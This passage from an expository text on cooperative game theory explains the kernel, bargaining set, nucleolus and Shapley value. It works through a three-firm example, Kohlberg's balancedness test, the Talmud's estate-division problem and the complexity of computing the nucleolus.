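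At (4, 14, 24) with M = 42, each pair has an excess of 2 and the single firms have excesses of −4, −14 and −24. A firm's best option without a second firm is to join the third, so every surplus is 2 and the division is in the kernel. At (6, 16, 26) with M = 48, each pair has an excess of −2 and the single firms' excesses are much lower. Every surplus is −2, meaning each firm would lose 2 by breaking with any other, and this division is also in the kernel because the surpluses are equal.

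The exception matters only when merging coalitions can reduce their total worth, because in superadditive games the kernel and the prekernel are the same. Suppose a law forces the three firms to run one joint service that earns only 24. The prekernel then gives (−2, 8, 18), which means firm 1 would have to pay to take part. Every pair has an excess of 14. The kernel instead contains (0, 7, 17), where firms 2 and 3 have equal surpluses over each other and each has a larger surplus over firm 1 than firm 1 has over it. They cannot use this advantage because firm 1 already gets only what it could earn alone.

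In *A Characterization, Existence Proof and Dimension Bounds for the Kernel*, Maschler and Peleg (1966) proved that if player k always adds at least as much as player l to coalitions that contain neither, then k gets at least as much as l in the kernel. By this measure, firm 3 is stronger than firm 2 and firm 2 is stronger than firm 1, which matches the order of the payoffs above.

The kernel can still contain many divisions. Maschler and Peleg showed that with n ≥ 2 players, its dimension is at most n − 2 − ⌊log₂(n − 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. The bound is 0 for three players, so their kernel cannot contain a line segment of divisions, and it is 1 for four. *The cooperative game theory foundations of network bargaining games* (Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2010) gives a four-player example equivalent to a glove market with two left-glove owners and two right-glove owners.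 If every left-glove owner gets t and every right-glove owner gets 1 − t, the division is in the kernel for any t from 0 to 1. Each owner can switch partners on the same terms, so nobody has an advantage over anybody else, even when one side gets everything.

### Why the kernel lies in the bargaining set

Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura (2019), in *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set*, give a short proof that every objection to a payoff in the kernel can be answered. Let x be in the kernel, and suppose that player i objects to player j with coalition S. If j receives only what j would make alone, j can answer by working alone. Otherwise i's surplus over j is no larger than j's surplus over i, so j can answer with some coalition T that contains j, excludes i and has an excess at least as large as that of S.

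To form T, player j must give each member their payoff under x, plus any raise i promised to those who also belong to S. The raises i promised all come out of the excess of S, so they total at most e(S, x), which is no more than e(T, x). Since e(T, x) is the money T has left after paying its members their payoffs under x, j can afford the counter-objection.

If the kernel is never empty, neither is the bargaining set. To prove that the kernel is never empty, say that player k *outweighs* player l when k's surplus over l is larger than l's surplus over k and l gets more than l would alone. The main step is to prove that outweighing never forms a cycle. Suppose that Ann outweighs Ben, Ben outweighs Cat and Cat outweighs Ann. Each player's surplus over the next is the excess of some coalition. Of these three coalitions, choose one with the largest excess. Say it is Ann's, which contains Ann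 and excludes Ben.

This coalition must contain Cat. Otherwise, Ann's surplus over Cat would be at least as large as Cat's over Ann, and Cat would not outweigh her. Ben outweighs Cat, so the coalition must contain Ben for the same reason. But it excludes Ben, so no such circle exists. The same argument rules out longer circles.

Every imputation therefore has at least one player whom nobody outweighs. For each player, there is a set of imputations at which nobody outweighs that player, and together these sets cover all the imputations. Each set is closed and contains every imputation that gives its player only what he or she would make alone. A 1929 theorem of Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz implies that such sets have a point in common. At that point nobody outweighs anybody, so it is in the kernel.

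Davis and Maschler had used the same kind of argument in 1963 to show that the bargaining set is never empty, with a justified objection in place of a larger surplus. Both results assume that the game has imputations, as every superadditive game does. Maschler and Peleg later replaced the topological argument with an algebraic one, which also showed that the kernel contains a core division whenever the core is not empty. The kernel may also contain divisions outside the core.

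### Reaching the kernel by transfers

The existence proof doesn't show how players could arrive at a kernel division. At a conference in Jerusalem in 1965, Maschler suggested a procedure. When two players have unequal surpluses, the one with the smaller surplus pays half the difference to the other, or less if the full amount would leave the payer with less than he or she could make alone. The payment raises the payer's surplus and lowers the recipient's by the same amount. Other pairs may now be out of balance, so the process continues. Maschler could not prove that it converges, but Stearns (1968), in *Convergent transfer schemes for N-person games*, proved that it does, provided that the players keep returning to the largest transfer available.

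The process starts from the equal division (14, 14, 14) with M = 42. Firm 3's surplus over firm 1 is 12, obtained by joining firm 2, while firm 1's surplus over firm 3 is −8. The difference of 20 is the largest for any pair, so firm 1 pays firm 3 half of it, 10. This gives (4, 14, 24), and the process ends after one transfer.

If firms 1 and 2 settle their difference first, the path is longer. Firm 2's surplus over firm 1 is 12 and firm 1's over firm 2 is 2, so firm 1 pays 5 to firm 2.

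| Transfer | Division | Excess of 12 | Excess of 13 | Excess of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (14, 14, 14) | −8 | 2 | 12 |
| Firm 1 pays firm 2: 5 | (9, 19, 14) | −8 | 7 | 7 |
| Firm 1 pays firm 3: 7.5 | (1.5, 19, 21.5) | −0.5 | 7 | −0.5 |
| Firm 2 pays firm 3: 3.75 | (1.5, 15.25, 25.25) | 3.25 | 3.25 | −0.5 |
| Firm 2 pays firm 1: 1.875 | (3.375, 13.375, 25.25) | 3.25 | 1.375 | 1.375 |

After the first transfer, the largest difference in surplus is 15, and every later transfer halves it. The division approaches (4, 14, 24) but never reaches it. Meinhardt (2025) notes in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Computing the Nucleolus* that these shrinking payments make the scheme slow on a computer, and describes another method that changes all the payoffs at once and finds a prekernel division in at most n(n − 1)/2 − 1 steps.

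Players will not necessarily return to a kernel division after a small disturbance. In the market with two gloves of each kind, a disturbance that changes the value of t leaves the division in the kernel, so no further transfers follow. Kalai, Maschler and Owen (1975), in *Asymptotic stability and other properties of trajectories and transfer sequences*, proved that the nucleolus is the only division to which the transfers can always return after a small disturbance, and that they do so only if no other divisions in the set they lead to lie arbitrarily close to it.

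### Does the kernel compare different people's gains?

The kernel sets k's possible gain equal to l's, which seems to require that a gain of 2 means the same to both. Many economists reject such comparisons because they know of no common scale for measuring two people's satisfaction. The comparison may be acceptable between firms that count only profit, but less so between a poor farmer and a rich landlord. Maschler and Peleg acknowledged the problem, writing that the kernel reflects a balance of power if the payoffs are in units that can be compared between people. They also wrote that the arguments for expecting players to prefer the kernel to the rest of the bargaining set were "not too convincing". Davis and Maschler had also published an example in which the kernel's prediction "seems frustrating".

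In 1979, Maschler, Peleg and Shapley gave a reply that works for kernel divisions in the core. If everyone else's payoff is held fixed, k and l can move money between themselves until some coalition would block. The stopping points in the two directions are the ends of their bargaining range. Each unit that l pays k adds one to the excess of every coalition that contains l but not k. If l's surplus over k is −2, l can pay k up to 2, and one of these coalitions would block if l paid more. Likewise, k's surplus over l determines how much k can pay l. The two surpluses are therefore equal exactly when the division is at the midpoint of the range.

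At (6, 16, 26) with M = 48, firms 1 and 2 have 22 to share if firm 3 keeps 26. The core allows firm 1 at most 8 and firm 2 at most 18, so firm 1 can get anything from 4 to 8. The kernel gives it 6, the midpoint, and also splits the ranges for the other two pairs in half. Measuring one player's payoff in different units doesn't move the midpoint, so finding it requires no comparison of utilities.

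When the core is empty, there is no such range to split. Serrano (1997), in *Reinterpreting the kernel*, extended the reply to this case by treating each pair of players as bargaining with outside options. Player k's outside option is the most that k could keep by joining other players, without l, and paying them what they get now. The kernel gives k and l their outside options and splits the rest of their joint payoff equally. At (6, 16, 26), firms 2 and 3 have 42 between them. Firm 2 could join firm 1, pay it 6 and keep 14, and firm 3 could do the same and keep 24. These options add up to 38, leaving 4, so each firm gets 2 more than its option.

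At (4, 14, 24) with M = 42, the same two firms have 38 between them, but their options are 16 and 26, which add up to 42. They share the shortfall equally, so each gets 2 less than its option. This is harder to interpret as a bargain, because a firm that could have 16 elsewhere would normally refuse 14. The explanation has to come from the bargaining set. Both options depend on firm 1 accepting 4, but firm 1 could ask for more, and it cannot work with both firms at once. The outside options are therefore not secure, and the kernel shows at most that the firms' claims are equally strong.

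The idea of splitting the gain over outside options also arose separately in work on networks, where people choose which of their neighbors to sign contracts with. Bateni and colleagues call an outcome balanced if each contracting pair splits equally what it earns beyond the two partners' outside options. They proved that the balanced outcomes are exactly the prekernel when each player on one side of the market can sign only one contract. In 1986, Bezalel Peleg gave another justification for the prekernel by deriving it from axioms.

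### Convex games

In convex games these solutions fit together closely. Suppose that x is an imputation outside the core, and let m be the largest excess of any coalition, which is positive. Convexity implies that

e(S, x) + e(T, x) ≤ e(S ∪ T, x) + e(S ∩ T, x).

Suppose a division x of a convex game is not in the core, so the largest excess m of any coalition at x is positive. If S and T both have excess m, convexity implies that the excesses of their union and intersection add up to at least 2m. Neither can exceed m, so both equal m. The grand coalition and the empty set have excess 0, so the union is not the grand coalition and the intersection is not empty. Repeating this argument for all coalitions with excess m shows that some player k belongs to all of them and some player l belongs to none. Then k's surplus over l is m and l's surplus over k is smaller, so x is not in the kernel. Every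 kernel division of a convex game is therefore in the core.

In *The Kernel and Bargaining Set for Convex Games*, Maschler, Peleg and Shapley (1967) further showed that k has a justified objection against l. For the objection to be justified, k must divide the gain m among the partners so that l cannot win any group of them back. Suitable payments form a core division of a smaller convex game among those partners, and they exist because every convex game has a nonempty core. The bargaining set of a convex game therefore equals its core. They also proved that the kernel lies in the interior of the core, unless the core is flat because the game splits into separate games. They later proved that the kernel is a single division, the nucleolus.

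The three-firm game is convex when M = 80. Across the divisions in its bargaining set, firm 1 gets from 0 to 40, firm 2 from 0 to 50 and firm 3 from 0 to 60. Its kernel contains only the division (20, 25, 35). At that division, firms 1 and 2 have surpluses of −20 over each other, as do firms 1 and 3, while firms 2 and 3 have surpluses of −25 over each other.

This equivalence makes justified objections easier to find, since in a convex game one only has to look for a coalition that can block. Delbianco and Tohmé (2026), in *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution*, applied it to a statistical model that predicts mobile phone prices from their features. They treated the features as players and the variation in price that a set of features accounts for as its worth, which gave a convex game. A common method of dividing credit among the features gave ratings, ROM and battery together less than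 their worth, so this division was outside the core and open to a justified objection.

Outside convex games, the core and the bargaining set can differ even when the core is not empty. Atay, Núñez and Solymosi showed this in *A note on the non-coincidence of the core and the bargaining set* (2025) for markets where participants on one side can have several partners but those on the other side have only one, as when firms hire workers.

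## The nucleolus: making the largest complaint as small as possible

The kernel compares players two at a time, and it can contain many divisions, as in the market with two gloves of each kind. The core can also contain many divisions, or none. Schmeidler (1969), in *The nucleolus of a characteristic function game*, proposed a solution that compares all the coalitions at once and always gives exactly one division. A coalition's excess measures its complaint, and the nucleolus makes the largest complaint as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on.

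### Comparing lists of complaints

For a division x, let θ(x) be the list of excesses of every coalition except N, from largest to smallest. Of two divisions, the better one has the smaller number at the first place where their lists differ. The *nucleolus* is the imputation with the best list, and the *prenucleolus* has the best list among all divisions, including those that give a player less than he or she would make alone.

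Iñarra and colleagues illustrate the comparison with the three-firm game at M = 42:

| Division | Excesses, largest first |
|---|---|
| (14, 14, 14) | 12, 2, −8, −14, −14, −14 |
| (4, 24, 14) | 12, 2, −4, −8, −14, −24 |
| (4, 14, 24) | 2, 2, 2, −4, −14, −24 |

If firm 1 gives 10 to firm 2, the two largest complaints stay at 12 and 2 but the third rises from −8 to −4, so the equal division is better. If firm 1 gives the 10 to firm 3 instead, the largest complaint falls to 2. This division, (4, 14, 24), is the nucleolus.

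The philosopher John Rawls judged a society by the position of its worst-off members. Iñarra and colleagues read the nucleolus as applying the same principle to a society whose members are coalitions. The nucleolus equalizes the positions of coalitions as far as possible, which may leave the players with very unequal payoffs.

### Why there is always exactly one

The largest excess changes continuously with the division, and the set of imputations is closed and bounded, so some imputations make the largest excess as small as possible. These imputations also form a closed and bounded set, so some of them make the second largest excess as small as possible. The same argument applies to each remaining excess. The number of coalitions is finite, so the process ends with at least one imputation left.

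Suppose that two different imputations, x and y, were left. They would have the same list θ. At the midpoint between them, each coalition's excess is the average of its excesses at x and y. The coalition with the largest excess at the midpoint has an excess at x and at y of at most the first number in θ. The average is therefore at most that number, and equals it only if both excesses do. If they do, the same argument applies to the coalition with the second largest excess, and so on down the list. Either the midpoint has a better list, which contradicts the choice of x and y, or every coalition has the same excess at both. In the second case each player gets the same payoff at both, so x and y are the same.

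The nucleolus lies in the core whenever the core is nonempty, because no coalition has a positive excess at a core division and the largest excess at the nucleolus is no greater than at any other imputation.

The nucleolus also always lies in the kernel. If it did not, some player k would have a larger surplus over a player l than l has over k, and l would be getting more than l could make alone. If l then pays k a small amount, the excesses of coalitions that contain k but not l fall. The excesses of coalitions that contain l but not k rise, but they stay below k's old surplus over l if the payment is small enough. Excesses above that surplus don't change, and fewer coalitions have an excess equal to it, so the list of excesses improves. This contradicts the definition of the nucleolus.

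These facts determine the nucleolus in several earlier examples. At M = 45 the three-firm core contains only the division (5, 15, 25), which is therefore the nucleolus. In the market with one left glove and two right gloves, the nucleolus gives everything to the left-glove owner and nothing to the right-glove owners, as the core does. With two gloves of each kind, exchanging the roles of left and right leaves the game unchanged. Because the nucleolus is unique, it must also stay unchanged, so every owner gets one half.

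In a superadditive game the nucleolus and the prenucleolus are the same. Suppose the prenucleolus gave player i less than i could make alone. Adding i to any coalition would then raise its excess, so every coalition with the largest excess would contain i. The other players could each pay i a little and reduce all of those excesses, which contradicts the definition of the prenucleolus. The two solutions can differ when merging reduces the total. In the joint service that earns only 24, the prenucleolus is (−2, 8, 18) and the nucleolus is (0, 7, 17).

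### Kohlberg's test

The definition requires comparing a division with every other imputation. In 1971 Elon Kohlberg found a test that needs only the division itself. The test starts with the family of coalitions that have the largest excess, then adds those with the second largest, and so on. The division is the prenucleolus exactly when the family at each step is balanced, meaning that its coalitions can be given positive weights so that the weights of the coalitions containing each player add up to 1.

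To see why, suppose that the players move money among themselves so that player i gains yᵢ, where the gains and losses add up to 0. Suppose also that no coalition in a balanced family loses, so y(S) ≥ 0 for each of them. Then

Σ λ(S) y(S) = y(N) = 0,

and since the weights are positive, every y(S) must be 0. No payment can therefore reduce one complaint in the family without increasing another. If the family isn't balanced, the duality of linear programming gives a set of payments that reduces at least one of these complaints and increases none. A small enough payment of this kind improves the list.

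At (6, 16, 26) with M = 48, the three pairs have excesses of −2 and the single firms have −6, −16 and −26. The families pass the test with these weights:

| Family | 12 | 13 | 23 | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three pairs | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | | | |
| Firm 1 added | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | | |
| Firm 2 added | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | |
| Firm 3 added | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

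The division (8, 18, 22), a corner of the core, fails the balance test, so it is not the nucleolus. Its largest excess is 0, for the pairs 13 and 23. Firm 1 belongs only to the first pair and firm 2 only to the second, so each pair needs a weight of 1. Firm 3 belongs to both, so its weights add up to 2 instead of 1. Firms 1 and 2 could reduce both complaints by each paying firm 3 a small amount.

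The test for the nucleolus differs slightly, because a player who gets only what he or she is worth alone cannot give up any payoff. Such players may be added to any family as single-player coalitions, with a weight of 0 or more. At (0, 7, 17) in the game with a total of 24, the pair 23 has the largest excess, 16, and is balanced only when firm 1 is added.

Only the first row of the table was necessary, because the payoffs of the three pairs determine the payoff of each firm. Benedek, Fliege and Nguyen (2020) proved in *Finding and verifying the nucleolus of cooperative games* that the test can skip any coalition whose total follows from the totals already tested. With n players, the test then takes at most n − 1 rounds, whereas Kohlberg's version can take exponentially many.

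### A sequence of linear programs

Kohlberg's test checks whether a given allocation is the nucleolus. A sequence of linear programs can find the nucleolus itself. The first program finds the least core, the set of allocations where the largest excess is as small as possible. Some coalitions get the same total at every allocation in this set. The second program leaves these coalitions out and minimizes the largest excess of the rest, considering only allocations in the least core. Later programs repeat this step. Each program fixes the total of at least one coalition whose total could still vary after the earlier programs, so at most n − 1 programs are necessary.

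A legal problem about 2,000 years old shows the programs at work. In the Babylonian Talmud, the basis of Jewish civil and religious law, a man dies owing 100, 200 and 300 to three creditors and leaves too little to pay them all. The text gives the division for three sizes of estate:

| Estate | Claim of 100 | Claim of 200 | Claim of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ |
| 200 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
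| 300 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The first row is an equal division and the last is proportional to the claims, but the middle row is neither. One modern scholar suggested that somebody had copied the numbers wrongly.

Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, turned the problem into a game. The worth of a group of creditors is what they can get without going to court, which is whatever remains after everyone else has received their full claim, or zero if nothing remains. With an estate of 200, creditors 2 and 3 together have a worth of 100, because creditor 1 claims only 100. Every other group, except all three together, has a worth of zero.

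In the first program, creditor 1 has an excess of −x₁. Creditors 2 and 3 together receive 200 − x₁ and have an excess of 100 − (200 − x₁) = x₁ − 100. These two excesses add up to −100, so the larger is smallest when both are −50. This fixes x₁ = 50 and leaves 150 for the other two, each of whom must get at least 50. In the second program, the remaining excesses are −x₂, −x₃, −50 − x₂ and −50 − x₃. The largest is smallest when x₂ = x₃ = 75. The nucleolus is (50, 75, 75), as in the Talmud.

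With an estate of 100, no group smaller than all three can count on anything, so the creditors' positions are identical and each gets 33⅓. With an estate of 300, creditors 2 and 3 together can count on 200, and creditors 1 and 3 together can count on 100. The first program again gives 50 to creditor 1. In the second, the excess is −x₂ for creditor 2 and x₂ − 200 for creditors 1 and 3 together. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, so creditor 2 gets 100 and creditor 3 gets the remaining 150.

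The core of this game contains every division that pays each creditor between zero and the full claim, including the proportional division, so it would not have singled out these answers.

### The contested garment

The rabbis of the Talmud did not know the nucleolus. Aumann and Maschler noticed the match before they looked for a reason the rabbis could have had. They found one in another passage, where two people hold a garment, one claiming all of it and the other half. The Talmud awards three quarters to the first and one quarter to the second, because the second concedes half the garment and they share the contested half equally.

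The same rule works for two creditors. Each concedes to the other whatever part of the estate exceeds their own claim, and they split the rest equally. Aumann and Maschler call a division consistent if applying this rule to the combined share of any two creditors gives each of them the same amount as the division does. In the division (50, 75, 75), creditors 1 and 2 have 125 between them. Creditor 1 claims only 100 and so concedes 25, while creditor 2 concedes nothing. They split the contested 100 equally, so creditor 1 gets 50 and creditor 2 gets 75. Creditors 2 and 3 have 150, which both claim in full, so each gets 75.

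For any claims and any estate, only one division is consistent. If there were two, some creditor i would get more in the second than in the first, and some creditor j would get less. The garment rule never gives a creditor less when the pair has the same amount or more to share. So if the total for i and j is at least as large in the second division, j cannot get less there. If their total is larger in the first division, i cannot get less there, by the same argument.

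The kernel provides the link to the nucleolus. It gives any two players their outside options and splits the rest of their joint payoff equally. Creditor i's best option without j is to join everyone else, pay them what they get now and keep xᵢ + xⱼ − dⱼ, where dⱼ is j's claim, or to settle for nothing if that amount is negative. This is what j concedes to i under the garment rule, so every kernel division is consistent. Only one division is consistent and the nucleolus is always in the kernel, so the kernel, the nucleolus and the consistent division coincide. Iñarra and colleagues also describe Serrano's bargaining procedure, which ends in this division, and Sobolev's 1975 theorem, which uses a related consistency property to characterize the prenucleolus.

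As the estate grows, the rule divides it equally among the creditors until creditor 1 has half her claim, at an estate of 150. Creditors 2 and 3 then share every addition equally until creditor 2 has half of hers, at 250, and creditor 3 gets the next 50. Above 300, the rule divides the creditors' total loss as it would divide an estate of that size. With an estate of 400, the creditors lose 200, split 50, 75 and 75, so they receive 50, 125 and 225. *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors* credits the political scientist Marek Kaminski with designing glassware that divides a poured liquid in these proportions.

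The fit is impressive, but three rows of numbers are little evidence for a general rule. The claims total 600, so none of the three estates exceeds half the debt. Aumann and Maschler point out that a rule Piniles proposed in 1861 agrees with theirs up to that point and differs above it. Both rules therefore divide the Talmud's three estates in the same way. They differ on the garment, which Piniles's rule would divide into five eighths and three eighths. Using the garment to choose between the rules assumes that the two passages follow one principle. Some authorities deny this, because the two claims to the garment cannot both be true, whereas all the debts are valid. In support of the connection, the tenth-century authority Rabbi Hai Gaon had already proposed explaining the bankruptcy passage by the one about the garment.

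### How hard it is to compute

A game with 20 players has more than a million excesses, and one with 30 has more than a billion. Kohlberg showed that a single linear program can find the nucleolus, but it needs a constraint for each ordering of the coalitions. Owen reduced the number of constraints to about 4ⁿ for n players, which is still about a million for ten players. Benedek and colleagues start from any imputation and apply the improved test. When a family fails, the calculation also shows which payments between players would improve the list of excesses, so the algorithm applies them and repeats the test. Their published code handles games of up to about 30 players.

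In every game, the excesses of some set of at most 2(n − 1) coalitions determine the nucleolus, just as those of the three pairs do for the firms at M = 48. But finding that set is as hard as finding the nucleolus.

Many large games have a short description, such as a map of a network, from which anyone can work out the worth of a given coalition. For some of these games, the time needed to compute the nucleolus grows only as a power of the number of players. They include assignment games, in which buyers and sellers pair up, and several kinds of game on trees and other networks. For many other games the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that fast. *Faster Algorithms for the Least-Core value and the Nucleolus in Convex Games* (Maggiorano, Sosso and Stauffer, 2025) lists hard cases, including weighted voting games and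 sharing the cost of a cheapest connecting network.

Small changes in a game can determine whether its nucleolus is easy or hard to compute. In a *flow game*, players own links in a network, and a coalition's worth is the largest amount it can send from a source to a destination. *Flow Games with Public Arcs* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) allows some links to be public, so that every coalition can use them. If each link carries one unit, the paper's method finds the nucleolus in polynomial time even when the core is empty, which an earlier method could not do. If the links have different capacities, the problem is NP-hard. The method finds the coalition with the largest excess without listing coalitions. It looks for the flow whose value most exceeds the total payoff to the owners of the links it uses, which is a standard and fast calculation.

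Liu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *The Core and the Nucleolus of S-T Transversal Games*, obtained a similar result for networks of suppliers and customers. They compute the nucleolus in polynomial time when the core is not empty. The players own the links. A set of links can fulfil one contract if it connects every supplier to some customer and every customer to some supplier, and a coalition's worth is the number of contracts it can fulfil without using a link twice.

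### A disputed method for convex games

A polynomial-time method for finding the nucleolus of a convex game has existed since 2001, but it relies on the ellipsoid method, a technique for linear programs that is slow and sensitive to rounding errors. Maggiorano and colleagues instead split the game into smaller games. They first find a coalition that gets the same total in every least-core division, then treat its members and the remaining players as two separate games. In each, a group's worth is the larger of what it can make alone and what it can make with everyone in the other part after paying that part its total.

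With M = 80, the first step gives firm 1 a payoff of 20 and leaves 60 for firms 2 and 3. Firm 3 could make 30 with firm 1 and keep 10 after paying firm 1 its 20, while firm 2 could make 20 with firm 1 and keep nothing. Firm 3 therefore starts with 10, and the two firms split the remaining 50 equally. The result is (20, 25, 35), the same as the kernel.

Holger Meinhardt rejected the method in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Computing the Nucleolus*. He argued that when some players leave with their payoffs, a core division remains a core division, just as the nucleolus remains the nucleolus, so cutting up the game may produce a core division other than the nucleolus. In his four-player counterexample, the least core runs from (3, 3, 2, 2) to (2, 4, 2, 2), and the nucleolus is the midpoint, (2.5, 3.5, 2, 2). He starts at (2, 4, 2, 2), lets player 1 leave with 2 and finds that the nucleolus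 of the remaining game is (4, 2, 2) instead of (3.5, 2, 2).

But the method would never take that step. It separates only groups whose total is the same throughout the least core, and player 1's payoff varies there from 2 to 3. It would separate player 4, who always gets 2, and then player 3, who also gets 2. That leaves 6 for players 1 and 2. Player 2 could keep 1 by working with player 3, and player 1 could keep nothing, so player 1 gets 2.5 and player 2 gets 3.5. The counterexample therefore does not refute the method.

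He has stronger doubts about speed, estimating that the method would need fewer than 2ⁿ steps only for games with at least 44 players. Maggiorano and colleagues give a weaker guarantee still. With the best combinatorial routine they cite for finding the coalition with the largest excess, their limit on the number of steps grows as n¹⁸, which is less than 2ⁿ only for games with at least 126 players. Both figures come from upper limits that ignore constant factors, so they do not show how long the method takes in practice. Maggiorano and colleagues call their comparison with the ellipsoid method preliminary.

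Meinhardt prefers his own method, which searches for a kernel division. In a convex game, that division is the nucleolus. Each step solves a system of linear equations, and he says that n + 1 steps are usually enough. He has used the method on games of up to 35 players, on a computer with three terabytes of memory. His estimate of its speed assumes that all the players' surpluses are quick to calculate, but guaranteeing this in a convex game with many players requires the same kind of routine that makes the rival method slow.

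### Complaints per head

The nucleolus gives a complaint of 10 from one player the same weight as a complaint of 10 from a hundred players, which is only 0.1 per player. With M = 80, firm 1 gets 20 more than it could make alone, and firms 2 and 3 together get 20 more than the 40 they could make as a pair. The nucleolus treats these gains as equal, although firms 2 and 3 gain an average of only 10 each.

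The *per-capita nucleolus* addresses this objection by dividing each excess by the number of members, (v(S) − x(S))/|S|, and comparing the lists as before. It always exists and is unique, by the same proofs, because a coalition's excess per head at the midpoint of two payoff vectors is still the average of its excesses per head at those vectors. It also lies in the core when the core is nonempty, because dividing by the number of members never changes the sign of an excess.

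In the three-firm game, the two versions agree for M up to 60 because the pairs determine both. With M = 80, the per-capita version gives (16⅔, 26⅔, 36⅔), and each pair gets 23⅓ more than its worth, or 11⅔ per firm. Firm 1 gets 3⅓ less than under the nucleolus, and the other two firms get 1⅔ more each.

The per-capita version also responds more predictably when the grand coalition earns more. If v(N) rises by δ and nothing else changes, adding δ/n to each player's share in every division lowers every excess per head by δ/n, so the ranking of the divisions stays the same. Everyone therefore gains δ/n, provided the solution may give players less than they could earn alone. Under the ordinary nucleolus, a player can lose when the total grows.

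But in a convex game the kernel contains only the ordinary nucleolus, so whenever the per-capita nucleolus differs from it, some pair of players has unequal threats. With M = 80, firm 2 would lose 23⅓ by breaking with firm 1, while firm 1 would lose only 16⅔ by breaking with firm 2. The per-capita nucleolus also does not reproduce the Talmud's division. With an estate of 200, it gives the creditors 33⅓, 83⅓ and 83⅓, but the garment rule would divide the 116⅔ that creditors 1 and 2 receive differently.

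The choice between the ordinary excess and the excess per member depends on what keeps a group from leaving. If a breakaway group has to pay one fixed cost, such as a lawyer's fee for a new contract, its total gain decides whether leaving is worthwhile, so the ordinary excess is the right measure. If every member has to pay, as when each firm must move its own warehouse, the gain per member matters more.

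## The Shapley value: paying players for what they add

The core, the kernel and the nucleolus all start from what coalitions could gain by leaving. In *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953), Lloyd Shapley instead wanted one number for each player, stating what that player can expect from the game before it begins. Game theory assumes that people can evaluate any prospect they might face, including having to play a game. He concluded that "the possibility of evaluating games is therefore of critical importance" (quoted in Clark and Montgomery-Smith, *Shapley-like values without symmetry*, 2018).

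Shapley assigned each player their average marginal contribution. In a later paper, *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described this value as an unbiased measure of a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random.

### Averaging over orders of arrival

Economists have long connected pay with contribution, since a worker's wage in a perfectly competitive market equals what the worker adds to output. Young (1988), in *Individual contribution and just compensation*, points out that this is difficult to use as a sharing rule because individual contributions do not add up to total output, except in very special cases. In the three-firm game, what each firm adds to the other two is also the most it can receive in the core. These amounts add up to 54 when the total M is 48, and to 36 when M is 42.

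The mismatch arises because each firm's contribution is measured as if that firm arrived last. If the firms arrive one at a time and each receives what its arrival adds, the payments always add up to M, but they depend on the order. The *Shapley value* is the average of these payments when all orders are equally likely. With M = 48:

| Order of arrival | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
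| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 20 | 28 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 18 | 30 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 20 | 0 | 28 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 30 | 18 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 11 | 16 | 21 |

The same calculation gives (9, 14, 19) with M = 42. The definition uses the orders to calculate an average and doesn't assume that real groups form one member at a time.

With many players it is quicker to group the orders by who has already arrived. If there are n players, then |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! of the n! orders have exactly the members of S arriving before player i. The value of player i is therefore

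φᵢ(v) = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, including the empty set. In a superadditive game a player adds at least v(i) to any group, so the value never gives anyone less than he or she could make alone.

The average is easy to see for votes in a parliament, because a party adds 1 when it turns a losing group into a winning one and 0 otherwise. Serrano considers a parliament of 100 seats, where one party has 35 and five parties have 13 each. The large party decides the vote only if it arrives third or fourth of the six, so its value is 1/3, and each small party gets 2/15. These values are close to the parties' shares of seats. If instead two parties have 48 seats each and four have one each, a single-seat party decides the vote when it arrives fourth, after one large party and two small ones. This happens in a tenth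 of the orders, so a party with 1% of the seats has a value of 0.1. Each large party needs small ones to beat the other large party, and gets 0.3. The core is empty in both parliaments.

### Dividends

John Harsanyi, who introduced the idea of dividends, gave another way to reach the same numbers. The *dividend* of a coalition is the part of its worth that none of the smaller coalitions inside it already accounts for:

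d(S) = v(S) − Σ d(T), summed over the smaller coalitions T inside S.

In the three-firm game, single firms have a dividend of 0, so the pairs have dividends of 20, 30 and 40. The dividend of all three is M − 90. With M = 48 it is −42, since the firms together earn much less than the sum of what the pairs could earn. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its coalition:

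| Dividend (M = 48) | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12: 20 | 10 | 10 | |
| 13: 30 | 15 | | 15 |
| 23: 40 | | 20 | 20 |
| 123: −42 | −14 | −14 | −14 |
| Total | 11 | 16 | 21 |

With M = 42 the last dividend is −48, so each firm gets 2 less. The two methods agree because a coalition's dividend appears when its last member arrives, and each member is equally likely to be last in a random order.

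### Four axioms and one solution

Shapley did not begin with orders or dividends. He asked what properties a rule should have if it assigns one payoff to each player in every game. In their usual modern form, there are four:

- *Efficiency*: the payoffs add up to v(N).
- *Symmetry*: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them get the same payoff.
- *Null player*: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
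- *Additivity*: if two games have the same players, the payoffs in their sum are the sums of the payoffs in each, φ(v + w) = φ(v) + φ(w).

Serrano adds that the name "efficiency" fits only when the grand coalition is the best arrangement, as it is in every superadditive game.

Only one rule satisfies all four axioms. The proof uses *unanimity games*. In the unanimity game of a coalition S, written u_S, a group earns 1 if it contains every member of S and 0 otherwise. In the scaled game c·u_S, where c is any number, players outside S add nothing, so they get 0. The members of S are interchangeable, so they get equal payoffs, and efficiency makes each payoff c/|S|. The first three axioms therefore determine the payoffs in every game of this kind.

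Every other game is a sum of such games. The worth of a coalition is the sum of the dividends of all the coalitions inside it, including its own, so

v = Σ d(S) u_S.

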